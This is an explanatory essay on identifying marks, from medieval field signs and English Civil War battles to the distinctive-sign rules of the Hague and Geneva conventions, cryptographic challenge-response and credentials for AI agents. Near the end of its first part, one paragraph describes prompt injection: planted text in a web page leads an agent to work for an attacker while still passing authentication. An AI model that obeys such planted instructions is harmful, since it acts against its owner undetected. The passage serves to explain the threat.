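# Field signs, the distinctive sign in the laws of war, and markers for AI agents

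## What an identifying mark must do, and how it can fail

An identifying mark is a sign that a person, a vehicle or a machine carries so that strangers can tell what it is and how to treat it. Medieval and early modern soldiers wore field signs, improvised marks such as a sprig of leaves in the hat, to show which side they were on. From the nineteenth century, the laws of war required some fighters to wear a fixed distinctive sign and created protective emblems, such as the well-known red cross. Since the Second World War, military aircraft have exchanged coded radio signals for much the same purpose as field signs. Some operators now give credentials to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as using tools, websites or machines, to pursue a task. These credentials are signed digital statements about who or what the holder is, or what it may do.

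In all these cases, someone who does not know the bearer has to decide how to treat it, often within seconds, and the mark may be most of the information they have.

### Three questions, and a fourth

A field sign shows only whether someone is on one's own side. The distinctive sign marks fighters off from civilians so that the civilians around them can be spared, and it gives its wearer no protection. A red cross on an ambulance shows that the ambulance is protected from attack, whichever army owns it.

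Knowing that someone is not one of ours does not settle whether we may shoot at him. An enemy medic with a red cross armband and an enemy rifleman in full uniform are both on the other side, but we may shoot only at the rifleman. A mark can also serve one purpose well without serving the others. Pfanner (2004), in *Military uniforms and the law of war*, points out that armies design battle dress mainly for combat, in colours that make the wearer hard to see, and that on the battlefield they care about telling friends from foes. Badges and name tapes do show that the wearer belongs to an armed force, but an observer can seldom read them from a distance, and they may be meant mostly to help comrades recognise each other. The legal concern with separating soldiers from civilians is a much lower priority.

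None of these marks establishes what the bearer will do next. A soldier in the right coat can still desert. Similarly, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity systems for AI agents, that authentication (checking an identity) establishes who is at the other end of a connection but not what that party will do. Knowing an AI agent's identity reveals less about its behavior than it would for most machines, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

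### Two errors

Someone who relies on a mark can make two kinds of error. *Who Goes There* (1993), the US Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress on friendly fire, describes both. A shooter may mistake a friendly or neutral party for a hostile one, or a hostile party for a friendly one. The first error is called a false foe here, and the second a false friend.

A stricter check usually lets through fewer enemies but rejects more friends, so the right strictness depends on how much harm each error does. The Office of Technology Assessment compares two cases. In wartime, the US Navy treats an aircraft approaching a carrier as hostile until it proves otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through can disable the carrier for a long time. Fighters defending a wide area have more layers of defence behind them and lose much less by letting one intruder pass, so they assume that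 an unknown aircraft may be friendly until there is positive evidence against it. The same aircraft, with the same radio signals, could therefore be treated as hostile in the first case and as possibly friendly in the second.

Marks that rely on a coded question and reply sort craft into friends and unknowns. A correct reply is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because a neutral craft has no reply to give and a friend's equipment may be broken.

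### How marks fail

The simplest way for a mark to fail is to come off. Sprigs and similar badges were, in Pfanner's words, "easily lost or removed", and a soldier who has lost his looks like an enemy to his own side. He may also take it off on purpose, to hide.

The remaining failures mostly produce false friends. An enemy can copy the mark, which takes only seconds if the mark is a sprig from a hedge. He can steal a genuine one, such as a coat from a dead man or a key from a captured radio. He can also relay a live challenge to a genuine bearer and return the answer as his own. Suppose a sentry asks an infiltrator for the password. The infiltrator's accomplice, posing as a sentry at another gate, asks a real soldier the same question and signals the answer back, so the infiltrator can answer correctly without having copied or stolen the password beforehand.

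A mark can fail without any cheating if both sides happen to have the same one. For decades NATO could tell an enemy tank by its type, because the Warsaw Pact had its own weapons. But in the Gulf War of 1991, the Office of Technology Assessment recounts, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. A shared mark can lead soldiers to mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend.

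The hardest case is the genuine bearer who has changed sides. The 1993 report raises this concern about states, since an ally who needs the identification keys to avoid friendly fire might later become hostile. The mark is authentic and its holder obtained it properly, so a guard will find nothing wrong with it however closely he inspects it.

### When a mark stays informative

Marks are easy to abuse, so people have reason to heed them only if a hostile party would lose more by faking one than it would gain.

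Put numbers on it. Let *G* be what an intruder gains by passing as a friend, *k* the price of obtaining the mark, *p* the chance that a guard catches the fake, and *L* the loss if that happens. Faking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *k* + *p* × *L*.

Suppose an intruder spends 1 to make a fake mark, gains 100 if it passes and loses 50 if he is caught. If guards catch one fake in ten, he expects to gain 90 and lose 6, including what he spent on the mark, so he will wear it. If they catch seven in ten, he expects to gain 30 and lose 36, so he won't. He breaks even at a detection rate of 66 per cent. Making the mark harder to produce can also deter him. If he must spend 95 on it and guards still catch only one fake in ten, his expected losses rise to 100, against a gain of 90.

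If a guard faces 100 friends, all marked, and 20 intruders who all fake the mark, one marked person in six is hostile. The guard would have assumed the same proportion without looking for marks. If only two of the intruders manage to fake it, about 2 per cent of the marked people are hostile.

Biologists worked out the general form of this condition for animal signals. Under an older theory, signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are a burden to produce. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved that honest signals can impose little or no burden, even between parties with opposed interests. In their simplest model, signalling any quality up to one's true quality carries no penalty, and signalling above it is lethal. The penalty keeps everyone truthful, so nobody ever incurs it. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025),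 in *A general signalling theory*, restate the point more broadly and argue that biologists should drop the older theory altogether, because honesty requires that deception do the signaller more harm than good, however small or large the burden of the honest signal.

When a mark is easy to make, the penalty for lying often comes from the audience. Lachmann and colleagues use the classic though contested example of the male sparrow's black bib, which indicates fighting ability but takes almost no resources to grow. A rival that doubts the bib can come closer or start a fight, and other birds attack those whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen has no such test, since a mate's genetic quality shows only in the offspring, so the peacock's tail itself has to take a lot of resources to grow. This suggests that an easily made mark can survive where the guard can check the claim soon and punish a false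 one; otherwise the mark must be hard to make.

However, guards do not check at a constant rate. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a game in which the amount of faking and the effort put into detecting it depend on each other. Suppose catching an impostor is worth 50 times the effort of a perfect check. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than one bearer in fifty is an impostor. Below that level, guards relax and faking recovers. The level at which faking settles in this game therefore depends on how much guards care about catching impostors, not on how badly impostors want to pass. The model implies that moderately accurate checks may keep faking low even where the stakes are as high as in a genocide, though it gives no reason to expect faking to disappear.

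### Cooperation by tags

A separate line of work tests whether arbitrary marks can hold a group together without guards or punishment. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 simple computational agents (not AI agents in the present sense). Each has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance, which cannot fall below zero. In each generation, every agent meets three others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which inherit both numbers, with occasional mutations. The agents don't remember one another, and helping earns no favours in return.

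Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6 per cent of encounters. Clusters of agents with near-identical tags grew to three quarters of the population or more because their members helped each other. No cluster lasted, because sooner or later a mutant appeared whose tag lay within the cluster's tolerance but whose own tolerance was too small to help the others in return. The mutant received help, gave little, and multiplied to form the next cluster. The result also depended on the settings. Agents helped in only 4.3 per cent of encounters with two meetings per generation instead of three, and in 2.2 per cent when helping lowered the helper's score by 0.6. Riolo and colleagues suggested that people could use hats of a particular colour or secret handshakes as tags, which would make them similar to field signs.

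The criticism was that the rule did not let tolerance go below zero, so two agents with identical tags had to help each other, and at times up to 97 per cent of a cluster had identical tags. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, reran the simulation with one change, letting tolerance fall below zero so that an agent could refuse everyone. Helping fell to 1.48 per cent. Agents that only took help did best, and they did not need to fake a tag, because agents could now share a tag without sharing the habit of helping.

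Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model independently and found it even more fragile. They changed the condition for helping from "no larger than" to "smaller than", so that agents with zero tolerance no longer helped their own clones, and the rate of helping fell to 0.0 per cent at every setting they reported. Separately, a very small random error in copying tags from parent to offspring cut the rate from about 74 per cent to between 1.5 and 5.1 per cent, depending on how the program settled ties between equal scores. They read the original result as holding only for compulsory help among exact clones.

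In their reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues accepted that any one tag group can be invaded but denied that this prevents tags from sustaining cooperation. Cooperation did emerge in a more general version of the model, provided that agents who never help did not arise too often, because a new group could flourish as an invaded one died out. They also allowed that tags which are easy to copy might invite more invasion, whereas a language or an accent might resist it. Both sides can be right about their own simulations, but the exchange establishes that a shared tag sustains cooperation only while its bearers are disposed to cooperate, and nothing guarantees that the wearers of a coloured hat will be.

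### Showing a mark and proving a secret

A bearer has to reveal a sprig, a coat or a spoken password to use it as a mark, so anyone who sees or hears it can copy it. Cryptography can avoid this problem because it lets a bearer prove that it holds a secret without revealing the secret.

The secret is a key, which is a very large number. In the schemes that matter most here, keys come in pairs. The holder keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. A digital signature is a string of bits that the holder computes from a message and the private key. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that checking the signature takes only the public key. The check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. The US federal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), adds that the recipient can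 show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed.

The checker still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the checker already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. It normally has an expiry date. If the key leaks or the holder loses the issuer's approval, the issuer can revoke the certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid, but this helps only checkers who receive the announcement.

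A signature alone does not stop copying. An eavesdropper who records the signed message "I am a friend" can send it again later, signature and all, without understanding any of it. This is replay, and the Office of Technology Assessment identified it as a danger for coded radio questions, which an enemy could record and retransmit. The remedy is to make every answer new. Challenge and response does so in four steps:

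1. The bearer presents its certificate, and the checker confirms the issuer's signature and looks for expiry or revocation.
2. The checker picks a random number that it has never used before and sends it. This is the challenge.
3. The bearer signs that number with its private key and sends back the signature.
4. The checker tests the signature against the public key in the certificate.

A successful test shows that someone with access to the private key has just answered. A recording of yesterday's exchange would fail because yesterday's number was different. Otsuka and colleagues make the same distinction between the tokens that software presents to gain access to a service. Anyone who captures a bearer token can use it, but a proof-of-possession token needs a fresh signature for each request, so a thief would also need the key.

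This is a large improvement, but it does not prevent all the failures described earlier. It defeats the copyist, and two armies that choose their keys at random will not pick the same one by accident. A friend whose radio is dead still cannot identify himself, and a turncoat can still sign correctly. A thief with the private key passes until revocation takes effect, and where many units share one secret key, a single captured set can compromise them all until new keys arrive. Relay also still works, at least against the plain four-step form, because the genuine bearer answers the fresh challenge.

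### Why software is a hard bearer to mark

All of this assumes that the bearer is one thing in one place. A soldier has one body, and someone whose coat is stolen no longer has it. An AI agent, however, is made of data. It consists of a model's weights (the numbers acquired in training), settings such as written instructions and a list of permitted tools, and keys. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a saved model, a packaged program or an access key can be copied indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. The original stays where it was, so its owner may never learn that a copy exists.

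Even when a mark has not been stolen, it is unclear what it identifies. The survey distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently. A credential for one of these does not cover the others. In practice, organisations often don't make these distinctions. In one industry analysis that the survey cites, 45.6 per cent of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, which cannot identify a particular agent.

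One proposal ties the credential to the model by including a hash in the identity document. The hash is a short digest computed from the weights and the software version, so changing either invalidates the identity. But an exact copy of the model has the same hash. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware.

Copying probably weakens punishment too. A sparrow that cheats gets hurt, and in the arithmetic above the prospect of losing 50 was much of what deterred cheating. An operator who loses one instance of a hostile agent can easily start another, so either the deterrent has to reach the operator or the mark has to be hard to fake.

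Finally, a software agent can be made to change sides more easily than a soldier can. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its owner. The agent is then working for somebody else, but it will still pass the next challenge because it has the same weights and private key as before.

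## Field signs, passwords and the rise of uniforms, 1339 to 1918

Most soldiers in medieval Europe had no uniform. A lord's retainers often wore his livery, but mercenaries, as Pfanner describes them, dressed according to their own taste or means. If a general hired companies from several places, their clothes might not distinguish them from the enemy. Before a battle, he could order all his men to wear the same sign, which had to be something every man owned or could find within minutes. Soldiers stuck a tuft of grass or a few leaves in their hatbands or belts, or left their shirts hanging outside their coats.

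A few signs lasted longer than a day. In 1339 the men of one Swiss region sewed two white bands on their clothes in the shape of a cross to distinguish themselves from their Austrian and Burgundian opponents. In later wars, according to Pfanner, the Swiss wore the cross so that Swiss fighting for the enemy would recognise them and leave them alone. By then it showed where a man came from rather than which side he was on.

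By the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648) many soldiers wore coloured sashes or scarves. Imperial and Catholic troops wore red, and the "green" and "yellow" brigades of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus reportedly wore scarves to match their names. In the English Civil War, which began in 1642, Royalists tended to wear crimson silk and Parliamentarians orange, but practice varied a good deal. ScotWars' *Debate on White Favours*, a page by historical re-enactors, quotes the biographer Antonia Fraser, who says this variety is why commanders often chose a separate field sign before a major battle involving many regiments.

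Flags were of limited help because a soldier had to know them already. Pfanner thinks that soldiers attached such importance to them largely because, without uniforms, a man who strayed from the colours had no way to tell friend from foe. Crampton (2021) describes the cavalry flags of the English war as squares about two feet across, painted with mottoes, crowns, skulls or the hand of God. A regiment's troops might share a background colour or a motto, but no fixed system let a stranger sort the flags into regiments or armies.

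### Why armies used marks that anyone could copy

Field signs were easy to lose and copy, but they cost almost nothing and, above all, they were quick to introduce. A commander could mark thousands of men in a morning, including allies who had never served together, and could choose a different sign for the next battle. Deserters could not reveal a sign chosen after they had left, and an enemy had to see a new sign, understand what it was and put it on before the fighting ended. Field signs were therefore safest when they were new. Soldiers in Ukraine have used coloured tape in much the same way.

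Armies usually added a field word, which still worked when smoke or darkness hid soldiers' hats. The word served as both a password and a battle cry. These uses conflict, because a password has to stay secret and shouting it in battle reveals it to the enemy.

### Edgehill, 1642: a leaked word and some orange scarves

At Edgehill in Warwickshire, the first large battle of the Civil War, Parliamentarian soldiers learned the Royalist password before the day was over. Prince Rupert's cavalry broke the Parliamentarian left wing and chased it for about four miles. The English Heritage (1995) report on the battle quotes the Royalist Lord Bernard Stuart, who wrote that many of the fugitives saved their lives "by getting our word for God and King Charles". He does not explain how they got it, but they may simply have heard it and shouted it back. Copying the word let them pass as friends, and the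 Royalists could hardly have agreed on a new one during the pursuit.

A better-known story from the same battle involves scarves. Parliament's soldiers killed the king's standard-bearer, Sir Edmund Verney, and captured the royal standard. Edmund Ludlow, who served in the life-guard of the Parliamentarian commander, the Earl of Essex, saw an officer displaying it. In a memoir written after the monarchy returned in 1660, Ludlow relates that Essex gave the standard to his secretary, a Mr Chambers. A Royalist captain named John Smith and two companions then approached, all wearing orange scarves, Essex's colour. They said a penman should not have the honour of carrying the standard, took it from him and rode with it to the king, who knighted Smith.

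There is little reason to doubt that Smith brought the standard back. He afterwards wore a large gold medal with the king's portrait on one side and the banner on the other. The story that he used scarves as a disguise is much less certain and may well be legend. Ludlow saw the standard in Parliament's hands but does not claim to have seen it taken away, and a life of Smith published in 1644, long before Ludlow wrote, gives a different account of how he recovered it. If the story is true, the mark failed because an enemy could copy it or take a genuine one from a casualty, and because Chambers did not also ask for the field word.

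Ludlow's account of his own afternoon is better evidence of how marks worked, because it is first-hand. He and his comrades fired a cannon loaded with case-shot (many small balls packed together) at cavalry coming towards them from the Royalist side. The horsemen were from their own army, and Sir William Balfour was leading them back from an attack on the king's guns. The shot wounded only one man, because the gun stood on high ground and the crew had overloaded it. He was hit in the hand he was holding up to show that he was a friend.

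Later Ludlow lost touch with his unit and rode into a body of the king's infantry, but got past without anyone noticing he was a Parliamentarian. He then met Balfour's troop, which was on his own side, and some of the men were about to shoot him as an enemy when an officer recognised his face and stopped them. Both mistakes happened within a short ride and involved no forged signs. The soldiers either could not make out his mark or did not look for it.

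### Cheriton, 1644: the same mark on both sides

Smith died in the Battle of Cheriton, fought in Hampshire on 29 March 1644. A Royalist army of about 6,000 under Sir Ralph Hopton and the Earl of Forth met about 10,000 Parliamentarians under Sir William Waller. English Heritage records that both armies began the battle with something white in their hats and the same shout, "God with us".

Nothing suggests that either side had copied the other, and the coincidence is less remarkable than it looks. Commanders favoured obvious choices, which the enemy was likely to make too. White cloth or paper was easy to find and easy to see. "God with us" was already Parliament's usual watchword, which regiments in Essex's army carried on their flags, but a Royalist who believed that God favoured the king could find it just as suitable. If each commander had picked at random from five signs and ten cries,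 both the sign and the cry would have matched in only one battle out of fifty. If half of all commanders preferred white and half preferred the same cry, both would match in at least one battle out of sixteen.

The effect was probably worst in Cheriton Wood, which lay between the two armies. Waller had sent musketeers into it during the night, and in the morning Hopton sent Colonel Matthew Appleyard with 1,000 musketeers, in four divisions, to drive them out. The Battlefields Trust, a charity, describes a fierce and confused fight in which mist, smoke and trees made it hard to see, and blames the shared marks for much of the confusion. A musketeer who glimpsed a white scrap between the trees could not tell whether its wearer was a friend or an enemy. The field word was meant to help when the sign was in doubt, but if he called it out, an enemy could give the right answer.

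A soldier who still trusted the white scrap would let enemies come close, but once he discovered it was worthless, he had some reason to fire at anybody.

It is harder to judge how much the shared marks affected the battle as a whole. The fighting went on for hours among lanes and hedges, and English Heritage suggests only that the marks "perhaps" explain much of the confusion once units were engaged. There were other causes. The Royalist colonel Sir Henry Bard led his regiment so far forward that Parliamentarian cavalry cut it off and killed or captured every man. The king's horsemen had to enter the open ground through the end of a single lane, where the enemy could attack each body before the next arrived. The secretary of the Parliamentarian colonel John Birch called the battle a victory, "but the worst possible of any I ever saw". None of the eyewitnesses English Heritage quotes, however,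 blames the marks or describes a man shot by his own side.

The evidence that anyone fixed the problem is thin. Turnbull (2020), in *The Battle of Cheriton, 29th March, 1644*, writes that the Parliamentarians quickly changed their cry to "Jesus with us". But Turnbull is a historical novelist and gives no source, and English Heritage does not mention a change.

If the cry was changed, it would have been a poor fix. A new cry spreads by word of mouth, so for a time some men don't know it and greet their comrades with what is now the enemy's cry. The change would have stopped some enemies from passing as friends, but at the risk of making some friends seem like enemies. The new cry also differed from the old one by a single word, which would have been hard to make out over musket fire. Turnbull reports no change to the white in the hats, so that sign would have remained useless whether or not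 the cry changed.

### Marston Moor, 1644: a general takes off his sign

Three months later, on 2 July, three allied armies from Scotland, the eastern counties and Yorkshire fought Prince Rupert's Royalists at Marston Moor, near York. The allies had about 28,000 men against 18,000, and a mixed force like this needed a common sign. Simeon Ashe, a chaplain with the eastern army, wrote in an account printed by English Heritage (1995) that the allies wore a white paper or handkerchief in their hats. Their word was again "God with us", while the Royalists used "God and the King". Ashe mentions no Royalist sign for the hat.

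Sir Thomas Fairfax commanded the cavalry on the allied right. His men had to cross ditches and gorse and struggled to form up, but he charged with about 400 of them, broke the Royalists in front of him and pursued them towards York. He then turned back alone to collect the rest of his cavalry and found that the enemy had routed it. The Battlefields Trust concludes that he had little choice but to ride through the Royalist forces to reach the allied left.

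Fairfax writes in his memoir that when he found himself among several bodies of enemy cavalry, he took "the Signal out of my Hat" and passed for one of their commanders. He reached the friendly cavalry on the other wing with a cut in his cheek from the first charge and a wounded horse.

One early account conflicts with this. Captain William Stewart, a Scottish officer whose narrative English Heritage also prints, wrote that Fairfax, his brother and Colonel Lambert charged through to the left wing together with five or six troops of horse. Fairfax recalled that Lambert could not get up to him and charged elsewhere. Stewart may have merged several journeys into one. Fairfax's version is more credible than Stewart's, and certainly better supported than the claim about the orange scarves. Fairfax was describing his own ride, and a general had little to gain from inventing a story in which he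 hid which side he was on.

The mark failed here because its wearer could remove it at will. If the Royalists had no hat sign of their own, Fairfax did not need to copy one. When only one side wears a mark, the other side can recognise its friends only by their bare hats, so an enemy can pass as a friend by taking his mark off. A demand for the field word might have exposed Fairfax, but he does not mention one. Removing the white paper also put him at risk when he reached the allied cavalry, because he would have looked like a Royalist to them.

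### From the scarf to the coat

Pfanner traces the development of uniforms from scarves of one colour to coats of one colour, and then to coats of one cut. Parliament's New Model Army of 1645 replaced the separate signs of its detachments with common clothing. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, states began to keep large standing armies, and by the end of the century the idea of a uniform was largely accepted across Europe.

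The first uniform coats identified a regiment better than they identified an army. In Essex's army, Denzil Holles's regiment wore red, Thomas Ballard's grey and Lord Brooke's purple, while Lord Saye's and Lord Mandeville's both wore blue. Contemporaries called the king's foot-guards, who fought against these men at Edgehill, "the red regiment". The accounts of Marston Moor collected by English Heritage mention Royalist redcoats, whitecoats and greencoats. A soldier who met a stranger in red therefore had to know which regiment the man belonged to and which side its colonel served. As at Cheriton, the two sides shared a mark without either cheating, which helps explain why armies that already had coloured coats still put paper in their hats.

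The problem eased when a whole army adopted one colour. Pfanner notes that red became established for the English and grey for the French. Unlike a sprig, a coloured coat did not fall off in a charge, could be seen from behind, and was harder for an infiltrator to obtain. It also stayed the same from one battle to the next, so soldiers had time to learn it.

The drawback of that permanence was that a captured coat remained a valid mark for as long as the army kept the pattern. An army could replace a compromised field sign by the next morning, but it could not replace 20,000 coats that quickly. Coats were also easy to obtain. In a fight near Bradford in 1643, Fairfax saw four soldiers strip a dead Royalist colonel naked during the fighting, and they were back on their horses before the enemy had retreated. In 1644, Parliamentarian infantry who had surrendered in Cornwall were stripped of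 most of their clothes while under Royalist escort. Neither account involves a disguise, since clothing was worth taking for its own sake, but an army that acquired its enemy's coats this way could have used them to pass as the enemy.

Armies designed uniforms for display as well as to prevent mistakes. Pfanner writes that fashion and glamour took over in the Napoleonic period, when soldiers were showier and less comfortable than ever before or since. By the start of the Boer War in 1899, practically every country's army had stopped wearing dress uniform on active service. The laws of war had by then begun to require some fighters to have a distinctive sign, for reasons that had little to do with smartness or friendly fire.

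### Battle patches in the First World War

On the Western Front, British infantry now advanced in widely spread formations, and it was hard to tell which troops were which in an attack. From 1915, when the new volunteer divisions known as Kitchener's Army began to arrive in large numbers, units sewed coloured cloth shapes onto their tunics or painted shapes on their helmets. These battle patches became widespread after the Battle of the Somme in 1916. They had a narrower purpose than field signs, because the men already wore a common uniform and the patches only had to distinguish one friendly unit from another.

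Each division or brigade devised its own scheme, and some extended it to companies and even platoons. The shape of the patch indicated the brigade in the 50th Division, while the colour did so in the 55th. The 32nd Division gave each brigade a patch and added bars beneath it for the battalions. Every brigade used the same set of bars, so an observer had to see both the patch and the bars to identify the battalion. Men of the 74th Division wore the brigade's patch on the right arm and the battalion's, where there was one, on the left, so an observer who saw a soldier from one side might see only one of the two patches.

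Most of the patches were simple shapes in plain colours, which are quick to make and easy to recognise but allow few distinct combinations. At least 14 battalions wore a red square. As at Cheriton, the mark failed because different groups had chosen it independently, though the likely harm was smaller because all 14 were British. An officer who misread the square might have sent an order to the wrong battalion, but he would not have mistaken a German for a friend. The patches could still distinguish battalions within a single division. Where divisions mixed, a red square identified a battalion only to someone who already knew the wearer's division.

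## The distinctive sign becomes a legal condition for fighters, 1863 to 1977

In the 1860s, lawyers and diplomats began to use marks much like field signs to distinguish fighters from civilians. Soldiers use field signs to avoid firing on their own side, but the distinctive sign is meant for the enemy to see.

Pfanner connects the change with a change in war itself, as the fighting began to affect civilians directly. Many armies of the period still identified some of their men only by a shoulder band of a particular colour, so the drafters of the new rules accepted a distinctive sign as a substitute for a full uniform.

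The new purpose gave fighters less reason to wear a sign. A man who put white paper in his hat at Marston Moor protected himself, because his comrades were less likely to shoot him. A distinctive sign mostly protects the unarmed people nearby, and it makes its wearer easier to hit. In return, the laws of war offer him the status of a prisoner of war. An enemy who captures him may hold him until the fighting ends, but must treat him humanely and may not punish him merely for having fought. According to the casebook of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes these laws), fighters who had not distinguished themselves from civilians when captured can lose that status and face trial for their acts of war.

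### From the Lieber Code to The Hague

The jurist Francis Lieber wrote the first of these texts, *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, for the Union in the American Civil War. President Lincoln issued it on 24 April 1863. The Lieber Code, as it is usually called, did not yet make a sign a separate condition. It gave the privileges of prisoners of war to partisans, by which Lieber meant soldiers in their army's uniform who operated away from the main body. It denied those privileges to men who raided on their own account, "without sharing continuously in the war", and who went home between raids and put aside the appearance of soldiers. Captors could treat such men as robbers or pirates. Lieber objected to people switching between the roles of fighter and civilian, and clothing was one way to tell that they had.

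The distinctive sign came into dispute during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and 1871. French irregulars called francs-tireurs ("free shooters") attacked German troops and supply lines. The French government regarded them as part of its forces, but the Germans often refused to treat them as soldiers and shot many of those they caught. The Germans objected, among other things, to men who wore the blue smock of the French countryside with only a badge or armband to mark them. At rifle range these men looked like peasants, and they could pass as peasants at any distance once they removed the badge.

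In 1874 delegates from the European states met in Brussels and drafted a declaration on the laws of war. It never came into force, but the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 took over its conditions for irregular fighters. OpenCasebook's *Concept of Combatancy* reprints the 1907 text. Under Article 1, the rights and duties of war apply to armies, and also to militia and volunteer corps that meet four conditions:

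1. a commander who is responsible for his subordinates;
2. "a fixed distinctive emblem recognizable at a distance";
3. carrying arms openly;
4. conducting operations in accordance with the laws and customs of war.

The second condition seems to address both German complaints. It requires the sign to be "fixed", which rules out badges that come off, and "recognizable at a distance", which rules out badges that can't be seen from far away.

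Inhabitants of unoccupied territory needed no sign if they took up arms spontaneously as the enemy approached and had no time to organise themselves. Lawyers call this a *levée en masse*. These fighters had to respect the laws of war and, from 1907, carry their arms openly. The exemption lapsed once they had had time to form regular units.

The delegates also knew that Article 1 left cases open. In the preamble they declared that people the regulations did not cover were still protected by "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience", and that Articles 1 and 2 especially should be read in this sense. A fighter who failed the four conditions was therefore still supposed to have some protection after capture. But in both world wars, Pfanner notes, captors often executed armed people on the spot if they wore no uniform.

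### The Third Geneva Convention of 1949

After the Second World War, with its many resistance movements, states rewrote the rule in the Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war. Article 4(A) separated two groups that the Hague text had treated together. The first paragraph covers members of a state's armed forces, including any militia that forms part of them, and sets no further conditions. The second covers other militias and volunteer corps, including organised resistance movements, that belong to a party to the conflict. It repeats the four Hague conditions for these groups, replacing "emblem" with "sign".

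The rapporteur of the committee that worked on the definition explained that the separation was meant to avoid misunderstanding. When a later draft went back to the Hague wording, the Soviet delegation objected to identical conditions for armies and irregulars, and the conference restored the two paragraphs. The drafters saw no need to spell out the conditions for regular forces, which they thought met them anyway.

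The ICRC published a new commentary on the Convention in 2020, which Watts (2023) goes through paragraph by paragraph in *The West Point Companion to the ICRC Updated Commentary*. According to the commentary, an irregular group "belongs" to a party if it fights on that party's behalf and the party accepts this. The group as a whole must then meet all four conditions, and each member must also meet the two on the sign and the open carrying of arms.

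This ties a fighter's status to his comrades' behaviour. If 95 members of a 100-strong militia wear an armband and five do not, then on the Commentary's view the five lose their claim to be prisoners of war and the 95 keep theirs. If only five wear it, they will probably lose their claim along with the other 95, because the group as a whole has no distinctive sign. Watts doubts that individuals lose their claim for not wearing a sign that the rest of their group wears, since he cannot find a clear source for that rule in the Convention.

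### The distinctive sign is not a protective emblem

People easily confuse the fighter's sign with the red cross, partly because the terms for them overlap. The Hague text calls the fighter's sign an "emblem", while the online Guide to Humanitarian Law uses "distinctive signs" for the red cross and the other marks showing that attack is forbidden. The two have nearly opposite effects. A fighter who wears his sign correctly shows that he is a lawful target, and the enemy may shoot him at any time until he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. The sign helps him only after capture. The red cross protects medical staff who properly display it, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime.

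The distinctive sign is one of the conditions of an irregular fighter's legal status, whereas the red cross emblem only makes visible a protection that a hospital already has. An attacker who knows that a building is a hospital may not bomb it, even if it has no red cross on its roof. The Guide gives the example of Syria, where national law restricted who could use the emblem. After 2011, medical facilities in opposition-held areas often went without it, and many were attacked, although their legal protection had not changed.

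The laws of war provide no sign for ordinary people, houses or goods, and leave it to commanders to establish that a target is military before they attack it. Telling civilians from fighters therefore depends on fighters being recognisable, because civilians can be identified only by their lack of a mark, and anyone can go without one.

An army also does not have to tell its enemy what its mark looks like. Article 27 of the Hague Regulations requires the defenders of a besieged town to put visible signs on hospitals, churches and similar buildings and to notify the enemy of those signs beforehand, but no treaty contains a similar duty for uniforms. The closest rule, from 1977, requires a state to notify the other side when it incorporates a police or paramilitary force into its armed forces. Pfanner still thinks that armies should brief each other on their uniforms and signs.

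The treaties do not define a uniform either, and leave each state to do so in its own regulations. The US Army's 2002 rules ran to 369 pages but mostly covered discipline and pride in appearance. So a soldier facing an unfamiliar force may have to work out whether a green cap is a uniform, a distinctive sign or ordinary clothing.

### "Fixed"

Lawyers widely agree that an armband, a beret, a coat or an insignia is enough to count as a "fixed" sign. Pfanner points out that this does not fit the usual explanation of "fixed", which is that the sign must not come off too easily. A man can get rid of any of these signs in seconds, and he can get rid of a dress uniform too if he has to. It is hard to see why an armband should pass when the white paper that Fairfax pulled out of his hat would not.

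The word "fixed" still excludes an armband that a fighter puts on to be photographed and takes off to plant a bomb. But this has more to do with when he wears it than with how firmly he attaches it.

### "Distinctive"

A sign is distinctive if it sets its wearer apart from the civilians around him. In the *Kassem* case of 1969, an Israeli military court at Ramallah found that the mottled caps and green clothes of Palestinian partisans met this test, because the inhabitants of the area did not usually dress like that. The same clothes might have failed the test in a district where farmers wore army surplus.

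Pfanner relies on *Kassem* for the point about clothing, but in a footnote he also lists it among the cases in which fighters forfeited prisoner-of-war status by failing to distinguish themselves. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to conclude only that a court accepted something well short of a regular uniform as a distinctive sign. A US Air Force pamphlet of 1976 likewise accepted "less than a complete uniform", provided that it clearly distinguished combatants from civilians. Meeting the distinctive-sign condition does not secure prisoner-of-war status, since a group can still fail one of the other conditions.

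The US government took a stricter line in its case against John Walker Lindh, an American who had joined the Taliban in Afghanistan. Lindh argued that he was a lawful combatant and therefore immune from prosecution for fighting. Among other arguments, the government refused to accept the black turban worn by Taliban members as a distinctive sign. This was the government's position, not a ruling by the court. Under the approach in *Kassem*, it would matter how many ordinary men in the area also wore black turbans.

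### "Recognizable at a distance"

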